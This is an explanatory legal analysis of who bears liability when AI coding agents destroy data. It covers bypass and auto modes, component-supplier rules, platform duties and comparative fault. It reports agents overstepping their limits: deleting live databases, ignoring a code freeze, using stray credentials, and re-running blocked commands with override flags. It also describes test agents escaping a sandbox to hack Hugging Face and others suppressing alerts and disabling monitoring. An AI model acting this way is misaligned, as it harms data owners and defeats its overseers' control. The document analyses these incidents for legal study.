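If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 actions, using the first stage alone would stop about ten more dangerous actions and block about 8,100 more harmless ones, or roughly 780 unnecessary blocks for each extra dangerous action stopped. If each block wastes 50 cents' worth of time and computing, the stricter design is worthwhile when the average dangerous action would cause more than about $390 in damage. A live database is usually worth far more than that, but many of the things agents delete are not. Users might also get tired of the blocks and go back to bypass mode.

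The August study compared auto mode with people. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

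The study is good evidence that people doing routine work miss dangerous commands. It is weaker evidence about developers protecting their own company's live data, because the testers had nothing to lose. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas the overeager actions in the smaller test often looked like helpful work.

As in negligence, the claimant must link the loss to the missing precaution, so the choice of alternative design could decide the case. If people refuse only one dangerous command in seven, the claim that the harness should have kept its ordinary prompts looks weak. It looks much stronger to claim that the harness should have used auto mode, which blocked more than four in five dangerous commands in both tests.

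Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and people who choose different modes may do different work, so the modes may not explain the whole gap.

The danger of running without prompts also depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time in bypass mode and never in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with Full Access and 5.8% with Auto-review. Removing the prompts therefore added much more risk to Codex than to Claude Code, at least for this kind of attack. *Overeager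 Coding Agents* (2026) offers a way to separate the harness's effect from the model's by running several harnesses with the same models and counting the actions that go beyond the task.

### Misuse of a switch the maker supplied

A harness developer could argue that running bypass mode on a live system, against the developer's advice, is misuse. In most states, misuse is a defence only if the developer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

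Two New York cases about safety guards show when a design may be defective. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed. The manufacturer wasn't liable, because its customer had altered a safe design. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the manufacturer had made a forklift's overhead guard removable, and falling goods injured a driver who was working without it. The court let his claim proceed, because the manufacturer may have intended people to use the forklift without the guard.

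Bypass mode is more like the forklift. The maker built the switch, named it and explained how to use it. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. Anthropic also says that the payroll company Gusto, a customer, adopted auto mode because tiredness with prompts was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Anthropic can hardly claim that it didn't expect this behaviour. The EU recitals treat even some misuse as foreseeable, including mistakes caused by a lack of concentration.

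The claimant must also show that a safer version would have been reasonable, because a design isn't defective just because its maker foresaw how it would be used. Knife makers know that people will cut themselves, but people still need sharp knives.

The developer might also argue that the user's decision to run the agent without prompts was a superseding cause, a later act so independent or unforeseeable that it relieves the developer of liability. Under the Restatement, a later act is not a superseding cause if it is one of the risks that made the original conduct wrongful. If the design is defective because people will leave the prompts off around live data, a user who leaves them off does not relieve the developer of liability. The developer would have a better defence if the user had deliberately told the agent to destroy someone else's records.

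Mukherjee and Chang make a related argument about users who can't see what an agent is doing. They propose judging an agent by its "operational agency", which covers what goal it pursued, what harm it could predict and what safeguards it had. These features would serve as evidence about the people and companies that designed and used the agent, and the agent would not become a legal person.

In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material without the user ever learning they exist. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the user's failure to stop these agents can't be a superseding cause, because the developer's design made that failure predictable. They would judge the user much more harshly for deliberately telling the agent to get around access restrictions.

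This reasoning clearly helps a user whose agent hides its actions or delegates work without telling them. It is less persuasive for bypass mode, where the user chose not to review each action. But that choice doesn't relieve the developer of all responsibility, because a user may agree to let commands run without review and still reasonably expect to see what happened and have time to stop the next one, which the nine seconds at PocketOS did not allow.

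### A driver who overrode the system

The closest comparable case to reach a verdict involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's braking. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

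*Benavides v. Tesla* went to trial on claims of defective design and failure to warn. The claimants said Tesla should have limited Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and monitored drivers more closely. Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was entirely to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Carscoops quotes Tesla's argument that carmakers "do not insure the world" against reckless drivers.

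In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those amounts are Tesla's share of about $129 million in total. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and the appeal was still pending in August. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies also objected to a duty to add features that aren't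 standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). If the court agrees, it may become harder to argue that a harness needed a safety check that its competitors also lacked.

For now, the verdict shows that a jury can hold a maker partly responsible even when the user overrode the system and stopped paying attention. The claimants' proposal to limit Autopilot to suitable roads resembles a proposal to limit bypass mode to containers.

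The comparison has several weaknesses. Tesla's critics said that the name "Autopilot" led drivers to expect too much, whereas a flag containing "dangerously" gives users little reason to expect safety. The argument about names fits auto mode better, because Anthropic markets it as a safer choice. A car is also plainly a product. The crash killed one person and injured another, so the claimants didn't have to persuade the court that it could award compensation for lost data.

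A harness developer would be in a weaker position than Tesla in one respect. Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road, and McGee didn't. The developer supplied bypass mode so that users could stop reviewing commands, even if it didn't want them to do that on a live system.

### Obtaining the evidence

In the Tesla case, an expert for the claimants recovered crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. Someone suing a harness developer could have similar trouble getting evidence, because the developer holds the test results and the records of earlier accidents. American courts allow broad requests for such documents, but many European courts do not.

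Under the EU directive, a claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The maker can try to disprove each presumption.

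The maker can also request evidence from the claimant. In a case like PocketOS, that could include the session log and the approval setting, which would settle whether anyone had turned off the prompts.

In most EU countries, manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This would be difficult for a company that had recorded similar accidents. The recitals also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

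### The losses that remain uncompensated

Even a claimant who proves a defect may recover nothing if the agent destroyed only business data. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer isn't liable in tort when a defective product damages only itself and causes financial loss, so the buyer has to rely on the contract. Most states have a similar rule, though they allow claims for damage to other property.

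The owner of a deleted database could argue that it is other property because it isn't part of the harness, but courts may not treat data as property for this purpose. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), a company lost its customer database through human error during an update. A California appeals court held that the company's property insurance didn't cover the loss, because nothing physical had been lost. The ruling interpreted an insurance policy, so courts don't have to follow it in product cases, but the loss was very similar.

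Suppose the software company spends $40,000 rebuilding "bookings-2" and loses $60,000 in sales. If a court treats the database as property, the company may recover both amounts. If not, the whole $100,000 is pure economic loss, and the company probably recovers none of it through product liability.

The EU directive is clearer, but it doesn't help businesses either, because they can't claim under it. Individuals can, but not for data they use partly for work. The recitals say this exclusion is meant to prevent too many lawsuits. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves losses from an AI agent with the client, and explains that the directive wouldn't make a seller repay the lost money.

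If the new rules had applied when Antigravity erased the Greek designer's drive, he might have been able to claim for private photographs, but not for work files or pictures he used both privately and for work. A laptop used for both would be covered if an agent damaged it, because the directive excludes physical property only when it is used exclusively for work. The designer would also have no financial loss from any files he could restore free from a backup.

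| Loss from a defective agent | American product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's illness gets worse | Covered, if the software is a product | Covered |
| A company loses its live database | Doubtful | Not covered |
| Clinics lose income but no property | Usually not covered | Not covered |
| A hobbyist loses private photographs | Doubtful | Covered, if recovery costs money or is impossible |

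The directive doesn't prevent a company from suing under its contract or national negligence law. But contracts for these products usually exclude liability for lost data, and a negligence claim may fail because the loss is purely economic. If Railway had not kept a copy of PocketOS's data, PocketOS might have proved that Cursor was defective and still received nothing for the lost database.

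## The liability of model providers and platforms

An injured person can also sue the company that trained the model or the company whose service carried out the command. Neither company normally knows whether the user turned off the prompts, because the model writes its command before any prompt would appear and the service receives the same request either way. Their liability therefore depends mostly on what they built and what they knew about it.

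### The model as a component

Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the models it uses, so an injured person can treat the two as one product with one manufacturer. When Anthropic sells model access to Cursor's maker, it is more like a supplier of parts for someone else's machine, and American law gives such suppliers considerable protection.

In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's version of the rule. A component supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in only two situations:

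- The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The case also involved a safety device that someone had turned off. Komatsu had supplied metal presses to a microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Each had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything crossed it. Another company, Orii, drew up a layout to the factory owner's specifications. The layout put a robot in the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that press's curtain off. A worker, McArthur Davis, reached in to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

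Davis settled with Orii. A federal trial judge rejected his claim against Komatsu, partly because the press had been safe when it left the factory. An appeals court then asked the Tennessee court what the state's rule was, so that court explained it without deciding whether Davis should win.

A model provider could make Komatsu's argument if it had trained its model to stop and ask before deleting anything, and a harness developer had then built a product in which nobody was there to answer. The provider could also rely on the reason for the rule, which is that parts suppliers would otherwise have to hire experts to inspect machines they had no role in designing. Anthropic, for example, didn't design Cursor's permission settings, so it shouldn't have to audit them.

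But Komatsu's work was largely finished once it had installed the presses. A model provider usually runs the model on its own servers, receives the conversation with each request, and produces the dangerous command. It may not know whether a sandbox or a person will stop the command, but it can change how the model behaves after release, which gives it more control than most parts suppliers have.

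In California, the injured person has to prove that one of the two exceptions applies, according to the Judicial Council's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025). The rule protects suppliers whose component is "changed or transformed" into a different product, but not suppliers whose own product injures someone when used as they intended. A claimant could argue that a model inside Cursor is unchanged and does the work its provider sells it to do. The provider would answer that its product is text, and that the harness turns text into action. Both descriptions are accurate, so a judge would have to decide which matters more.

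The new EU directive also lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective component. The component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave.

### When the model itself is defective

A given model is the same for every customer, so a claimant would have to challenge its design, including its training, and show that a safer design was feasible. A competitor's model can help show this. In prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned, attacks succeeded far more often against an OpenAI model than against Anthropic's latest models. The tests show that models can differ widely, though they measured resistance to attackers rather than ordinary mistakes.

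The strength of a claim against a provider depends on what the model did wrong. If it ignored an instruction, as Replit's agent did when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze, the claimant can point out that following instructions is a large part of what providers sell. But no provider promises that a model will always follow them, and one lapse in thousands of tasks doesn't prove that the design is unreasonable. The harness may also be at fault, because in a long session it may shorten the earlier conversation before sending it to the model and can lose the instruction. The claimant therefore needs a record of what the model received.

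Searching for credentials is easier to call a defect. An agent that reports a login problem and waits delays its user by a few minutes, while one that finds another key may gain access to systems nobody meant it to touch. The provider's best answer is that programmers want agents to read configuration files, which often contain keys. Providers therefore have to train agents to distinguish a key meant for the task from one that happens to be nearby. That distinction isn't always obvious, but at PocketOS the key was in a file unrelated to the task.

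Guessing before a destructive command is the hardest of these failures to judge, because a model that never guessed would be useless. But deletions require more care than most actions, and the agent can often check without asking anyone. Suppose that looking up what "bookings-2" contains costs ten cents in time and computing, and that one unchecked deletion in 10,000 destroys data worth $20,000. The expected loss from each unchecked deletion is $2, or 20 times the cost of checking. The provider could still say that it trained the model to check, but that such training doesn't always work. Experts would then have to argue over whether better training was available.

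For any of these failures, the claimant also has to establish whether the model or the harness caused it. If the same model searches for keys in several harnesses, the model is probably the cause, but if it does so in only one, that harness's instructions are the more likely cause.

Even then, a business that lost only data or money might recover nothing. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that negligence law should cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. This would help PocketOS more than the company in the clinic example, because using a stray key to delete someone's data resembles serious wrongdoing, while misjudging which database is a leftover looks more like ordinary carelessness. The paper also proposes borrowing the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets a court infer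 a defect from the way a product failed, without proof of exactly what was wrong with it.

### When the provider helps to build the harness

A provider whose model is not defective can still be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the model into a defective product. The Restatement's examples include designing a component specifically for the product, helping to change the product to accept the component, and playing a substantial role in choosing the component. Building a component to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough by itself.

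A guide to writing good instructions for a model would therefore not make Anthropic responsible for Cursor's permission settings. Google also supplies a small model that reviews risky commands in Cursor, but merely selling access to it wouldn't be substantial participation. That might change if Google had tuned the model for the job or helped Cursor decide which commands needed a person's approval.

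*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a teenager's suicide and a chatbot app, shows how a claim against a technology supplier can get started. The teenager's mother also sued Google, alleging that the app's model was first built at Google and that the company helped integrate it into the app and supplied cloud infrastructure. The judge let her proceed on the theory that Google was a component manufacturer, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's view that Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" supported that theory. Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, ABC7 News reported in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

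The ruling has limited value as a precedent. The judge had to assume at that stage that the mother's allegations were true, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Few providers have as close a relationship with a harness developer as the one she alleged.

### What a provider must do once it knows

A component supplier generally has to warn only about the risks of its own part, not those of the systems other companies build with it, according to Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*. A model's tendency to search for keys is a risk of the model itself, so a provider that knows about it should warn its customers.

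It is less clear whether the provider must also warn harness developers that they need a particular safeguard, such as a prompt before any deletion. Fischer (2002), a law professor, studied whether component suppliers must give this kind of warning and found that the cases often seem confused and contradictory on the surface. In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court required makers of ship equipment to warn about asbestos parts that other companies would add. But the rule applies only in maritime law, and only when the equipment can't work without the dangerous part. A model needs some kind of harness to act but can act without bypass mode, so bypass mode would probably not meet the second condition.

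A provider usually has no direct contact with another company's users. California law lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass on a warning if that reliance is reasonable. A provider could reasonably expect an established harness developer to read its safety reports. Relying on the developer to warn users would be much less reasonable if the provider knew that the developer was advertising running agents on live systems without confirmation prompts and leaving out the warnings.

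Reasonable care also requires more than warnings from a company that still runs the model. A provider that has seen its models misuse stray keys several times should at least investigate, try to train the behavior out, and test whether the training worked. It doesn't have to withdraw a useful model after every mistake, but continuing to sell one with a serious, easily corrected fault would be hard to defend.

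Providers usually publish test results when they release a model, and these can count as notice, meaning evidence that the company knew of a danger. The more closely the tested behavior resembles the accident, the stronger the evidence. Anthropic's published account of an agent searching files for keys describes behavior close to what happened at PocketOS. A report that a model cheats on coding tests would be much weaker evidence that its provider expected it to delete a database.

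The same publication can count against the harness developer, which had a chance to read it and add a safeguard. It may also count against a professional user, though fewer users read such reports. Reed and colleagues point out that companies often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when different companies' technologies interact. A provider that found a problem and kept it confidential could hardly blame the harness developer for not knowing about it.

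Using published tests in this way could discourage companies from publishing them. But withholding results gives a company limited protection, because a claimant can demand internal results in a lawsuit. Courts also expect manufacturers to know what an expert in their field would know, so a provider that did no testing would have to explain why.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A pending case in California concerns what OpenAI knew about its own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the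 test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted two and a half days, according to Xinhua's account of the filing, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's main allegations are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*:

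- OpenAI knew that its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to finish a task, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing them.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's computers.
- By its own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
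- It later admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta therefore calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. OpenAI says it has worked extensively and transparently to address the problem. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That reply may help OpenAI with the public, but it is risky in court because a danger known to the whole industry is easier to foresee.

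Bonta also cites OpenAI's own publications. In October, the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both reports appeared after the attack, so they can't by themselves prove what OpenAI knew in July. They are better evidence that the danger continues, which Bonta needs to show because he wants a court order to end it. To show what OpenAI knew by July, he relies on the warning signs and on the company's public statements about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade.

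Bonta is suing under California's law against unfair business practices and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He hasn't made a negligence claim, although these allegations sound like negligence. He wants orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of improperly obtained money and profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the business-practices law. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

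The case also differs from an accident in bypass mode because OpenAI had no customer to blame for turning off a prompt. It supplied the models, ran the test environment, set the task and removed the safeguards itself. Hugging Face had no part in the test. A ruling against OpenAI could influence what courts expect of a provider that has seen its agents misbehave, but it wouldn't show how to divide a loss between a provider and a user who chose to work without prompts.

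Florida's suit against OpenAI may test negligence more directly. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state filed it on June 1, with claims for negligence and strict liability. But the suit concerns ChatGPT, not an agent that broke into another company's computers.

### Whether a platform should question a valid request

A cloud host neither trained the model nor decided to use it. Its main argument against liability is that a request with a valid key is the customer's own act. Abdelwahab similarly describes Railway's API as running an operation when a program proves its identity and asks for it. Automated release scripts depend on requests running without a pause, and an unexpected confirmation prompt could leave a script stuck halfway through an update. A customer who has accidentally uploaded private data may also want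 it deleted at once.

Banking law offers some support for the host. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank had no duty to question a clear instruction from its own customer, even though fraudsters had persuaded her to send £700,000 abroad. In the United States, a bank can generally treat a business payment order as the customer's if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that it and the customer had agreed on. If a thief sent the order using information obtained from a source the business controlled, the business usually still bears the loss. A key taken from the company's own files would meet that condition.

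The same rules also support the customer. An American bank loses this protection if its security procedure wasn't commercially reasonable, and a customer could argue that a host's security isn't reasonable either if its tokens can't be limited to the job they are for. In *Philipp*, the court accepted that a bank must make inquiries if it has reason to suspect that someone acting for the customer is defrauding them. An AI agent is more like that person than like the customer. It isn't committing fraud, but the host may have similar reason to doubt that the customer wanted the result.

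Under a comparable rule that Reed and colleagues mention, from a United Nations model law on automated contracts, the user of an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. This rule would usually favour a hosting company over its customer, because deletion requests look much alike. But it would favour the customer if a program that had never deleted anything suddenly sent a request to erase a live database and its backups.

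A host that promotes its service to agents can also foresee that some requests will be mistaken, even if it can't recognise which ones, so it can't reasonably assume that every request is deliberate. Abdelwahab writes that many of Railway's customers now come to it through an agent. He says the connection between what an agent is asked to do and what it does is "looser" than for a person, and that an agent often can't tell a live system from a test copy. He wrote this after the PocketOS accident, but agents had been using Railway "for a while".

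Of the precautions a host might be expected to take, delayed deletion is the easiest to justify, because it costs little more than the storage and doesn't stop a script from running. A customer who needs immediate deletion could request it separately. It is also reasonable to expect a host to offer access tokens with limited permissions, though these work only if the customer chooses the right one. A duty to ask for confirmation again is harder to justify, because it interrupts legitimate scripts and an agent may answer the prompt itself.

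According to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), when a warning stops an automated command, the error message often includes the option that overrides the warning, and the agent adds that option and tries again. Madden, who leads the team behind the database management program Prisma, calls the resulting losses "tool failures". Recent versions of Prisma try to detect agents and refuse the most destructive commands until a person explicitly consents. This shows that a check aimed at agents is feasible, at least when the agent uses that tool. But Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent from connecting to the database directly if it has the credentials.

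Even if a host was careless, its customer may not be able to sue it for negligence. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court barred a borrower's negligence claim over a lender's handling of his request to change his loan, because his loss was purely financial and arose from their contract. A company that lost its database would probably face the same bar and have to rely on its hosting contract, which usually limits how much the host must pay.

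Data protection law may give the clinics and their patients more help. In the EU, a host that processes personal data must take appropriate security measures, which can include being able to restore the data promptly after an incident. People who suffer damage because the host broke that duty can claim compensation. American health-privacy rules require a host that stores patients' records to have a backup plan, although patients can't sue directly under those rules. Both laws make it harder for a host to argue that recovery is entirely the customer's responsibility, though neither forbids immediate deletion.

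### Safety fixes made after an accident

Railway extended its deletion delay to the API within days of the PocketOS accident. A company can improve a reasonable design after learning something new, so the change is not necessarily an admission of fault. The English judge Baron Bramwell made this point in an 1869 case against a railway company, refusing to accept that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

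Under the US federal rule, a fix made after an accident cannot be used to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. California's rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a carmaker had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after an accident. The California Supreme Court allowed the change as evidence in a strict liability claim, reasoning that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous just to keep such evidence out of court.

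| Purpose of the evidence | Federal courts | California courts |
|---|---|---|
| To prove negligence | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| To prove a design defect under strict liability | Not allowed | Allowed |
| To prove that the fix was feasible, if the company disputes it | Allowed | Allowed |

If Railway argued that its API couldn't delay deletions, a customer could therefore show that the API now does. Railway would be wiser to concede that a delay was possible but argue that its earlier choice was reasonable. The customer could respond that Railway's website already had a 48-hour delay before the accident. The rule wouldn't exclude that evidence, because it covers only measures taken afterwards.

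The timing of an accident matters for model and harness makers too, because they update their products so often. In a federal case, the rule would exclude Anthropic's March 2026 release of auto mode as proof that bypass mode was defective if the accident happened that February, but not if it happened that April.

Since July, OpenAI has tightened internet restrictions, isolated its test environments further and added monitoring. In its suit, California couldn't use these later fixes to prove that OpenAI had been careless, but OpenAI could cite them to argue that no court order is necessary.

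The federal rule protects a company mainly when it is the defendant. Most federal courts allow evidence of a fix made by someone who is not a party to the case. If PocketOS sued only Cursor, Cursor could probably tell the jury about Railway's new delay and argue that most of the fault was Railway's.

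## Dividing the loss: contributory negligence, comparative negligence and shared liability

Several parties may be at fault for the same accident, as when a user leaves confirmation prompts off, the model issues a command based on a guess, the harness runs it and the platform deletes the data immediately. A court then has to decide how much of the loss each party bears. It needs one rule for when the victim was also careless and another for when a defendant can't pay.

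The effect of turning off the prompts depends on who is suing. If the user lost its own database and sues the companies behind the agent, its carelessness in turning them off can reduce or eliminate its damages. If a clinic or a patient sues, the user is a defendant, and the same carelessness is a reason to make it pay. The rules on a victim's fault concern only the victim's own conduct, so a programmer's recklessness doesn't reduce a patient's damages.

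### When the victim was careless too

Under contributory negligence, an injured person who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing. The rule goes back to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), in which a man riding fast through Derby at dusk hit a pole that a householder had left across the road. He lost his suit because he would have seen the pole if he had been riding with ordinary care.

Every American state once followed the contributory negligence rule, according to Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence in Personal Injury Lawsuits*. Only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. still do. In those places, being one percent at fault is enough to defeat a claim. Some states don't apply their fault rules to product liability claims, according to the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's survey *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States*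 (2018, last updated June 2026). North Carolina does, so a company there that carelessly ran bypass mode on a live system couldn't avoid the rule by suing over the harness's design instead.

The other states use some form of comparative negligence, which reduces the victim's damages by the victim's share of the fault:

- **Pure comparative negligence** has no cut-off, so a victim who is 99% at fault can still recover 1% of the loss. Ten states use it, including California and, except for some car accidents, New York.
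- **The 50% bar** stops a victim who is half or more at fault from recovering anything. Ten states use it, including Georgia and Colorado.
- **The 51% bar** stops a victim who is more than half at fault, but one who is exactly half at fault still recovers half. Twenty-five states use it, including Texas, Florida and, since January 2026, Louisiana.

South Dakota has a rule of its own, under which a victim recovers only if their negligence was slight.

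In England, the UK Parliament's *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945* ended the rule that contributory negligence completely bars a claim. As the legal scholar Steele explains, courts must instead reduce the damages by whatever amount is "just and equitable" given the claimant's share of responsibility. The Act sets no percentage at which a claim fails.

The Act is mainly about negligence. In *Barclays Bank v. Fairclough Building* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to reduce damages for breach of a strict contractual promise, one that a party can break without being careless. If the software company had strictly promised to keep the clinics' records safe, a clinic's carelessness wouldn't reduce its claim under that promise.

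When a company is the victim, its fault generally includes the fault of its employees at work. A firm that sues over its own lost database usually can't excuse itself by blaming a junior developer.

### The last clear chance

Courts found the complete bar so harsh that they made an exception, the doctrine of last clear chance. It lets a careless victim recover in full if the defendant had the last chance to prevent the harm and carelessly missed it. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a man tied his donkey's front feet together and left it on a public road, where a wagon ran it over. The owner recovered the donkey's value because the driver could have avoided it by going at a sensible speed.

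The last clear chance doctrine survives mainly in places that keep contributory negligence. Most states that adopted comparative negligence have dropped it as a separate rule, as California did when it made the change in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975). Juries in those states can instead give a larger share of the fault to a defendant who missed an easy chance to prevent the harm.

A user in Virginia whose agent had deleted the user's database would want to argue that the harness developer or the platform had the last clear chance to prevent the loss. Both came after the user in the sequence, but courts usually also require that the defendant knew or should have known of the danger and still had time to act. A cloud host that automatically carries out a valid request probably doesn't meet those conditions, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left little time to act.

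The argument is much stronger after the deletion. Suppose the user calls the host an hour later, while a recoverable copy still exists, and the host's staff promise to keep it but carelessly let it expire. Because the host knew of the danger and had plenty of time to act, the user might recover the whole loss despite having turned off the prompts.

The case would be harder if the harness had labelled the command as a mass deletion and run it anyway. Courts developed the doctrine for people such as wagon drivers, and it is unclear whether they would treat a software label as the developer's own knowledge.

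### The user sues over its own database

Suppose the software company sues over its own loss of $100,000, the court would compensate it for lost data, and no contract limits the claim. The jury finds the user 55% at fault, the harness developer 25%, the platform 15% and the model provider 5%. These shares are invented to show how the rules work, and a real jury could choose very different ones.

The table also shows what happens if the user's share is lower and the harness developer's share rises to match.

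| Rule | User 55% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 45% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative negligence | $45,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| 50% bar | $0 | $0 | $55,000 |
| 51% bar | $0 | $50,000 | $55,000 |

If the user's share of fault falls from 55% to 45%, the user recovers $10,000 more under pure comparative negligence and $55,000 more in a state with either bar. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, calls this the "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). She says the argument for a bar is that at some point people are responsible for their own harm.

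That argument has some force against a user who knowingly ran bypass mode with a live key. But nobody can measure fault to the nearest percentage point, so jurors choose the number by judgment. Near the threshold, a fact that would barely change anyone's opinion of the user, such as whether an employee ever saw the warning dialog, could decide the whole claim.

The outcome can also depend on which state's law applies. If the choice-of-law clauses in the companies' business contracts also cover negligence claims, which depends on their wording, a user who was 55% at fault could not recover damages for negligence from Anysphere under Texas law, but could still recover reduced damages from Anthropic under California law. Any remaining claim would be subject to the relevant company's limits on liability.

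Michigan and Minnesota depart from the table in ways that affect this example. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer note that Michigan's bar applies only to non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain. A lost database is an economic loss, so a user who was 55% at fault could still recover $45,000 there. Minnesota compares the victim's fault with each defendant's separately. With the user at 45% and the harness developer at 35%, the user is more at fault than any single defendant and recovers nothing, even though the three companies together bear most of the fault.

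### A customer sues and the user cannot pay

Now suppose that the victim is one of the clinics. It lost $100,000 in cancelled appointments and staff time, and it had ignored the software company's advice to download a weekly copy of its bookings. Assume the following shares of fault:

- user: 55%
- harness developer: 20%
- platform: 10%
- model provider: 5%
- clinic: 10%

If every defendant can pay, the clinic recovers $90,000 under any form of comparative negligence, because its 10% share of the fault is far below either bar and the user's 55% doesn't count against the clinic. But a small software company that has just lost its main database may well be bankrupt and uninsured, and then someone else has to bear its $55,000 share.

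Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, so the clinic collects $35,000 from the three solvent companies and bears the rest of the loss. Under *joint and several liability*, the clinic may collect the whole $90,000 from any one defendant at fault, and the defendants must then divide the cost among themselves. A third approach, *reallocation*, divides the share that can't be collected among everyone else, including the clinic, in proportion to their fault.

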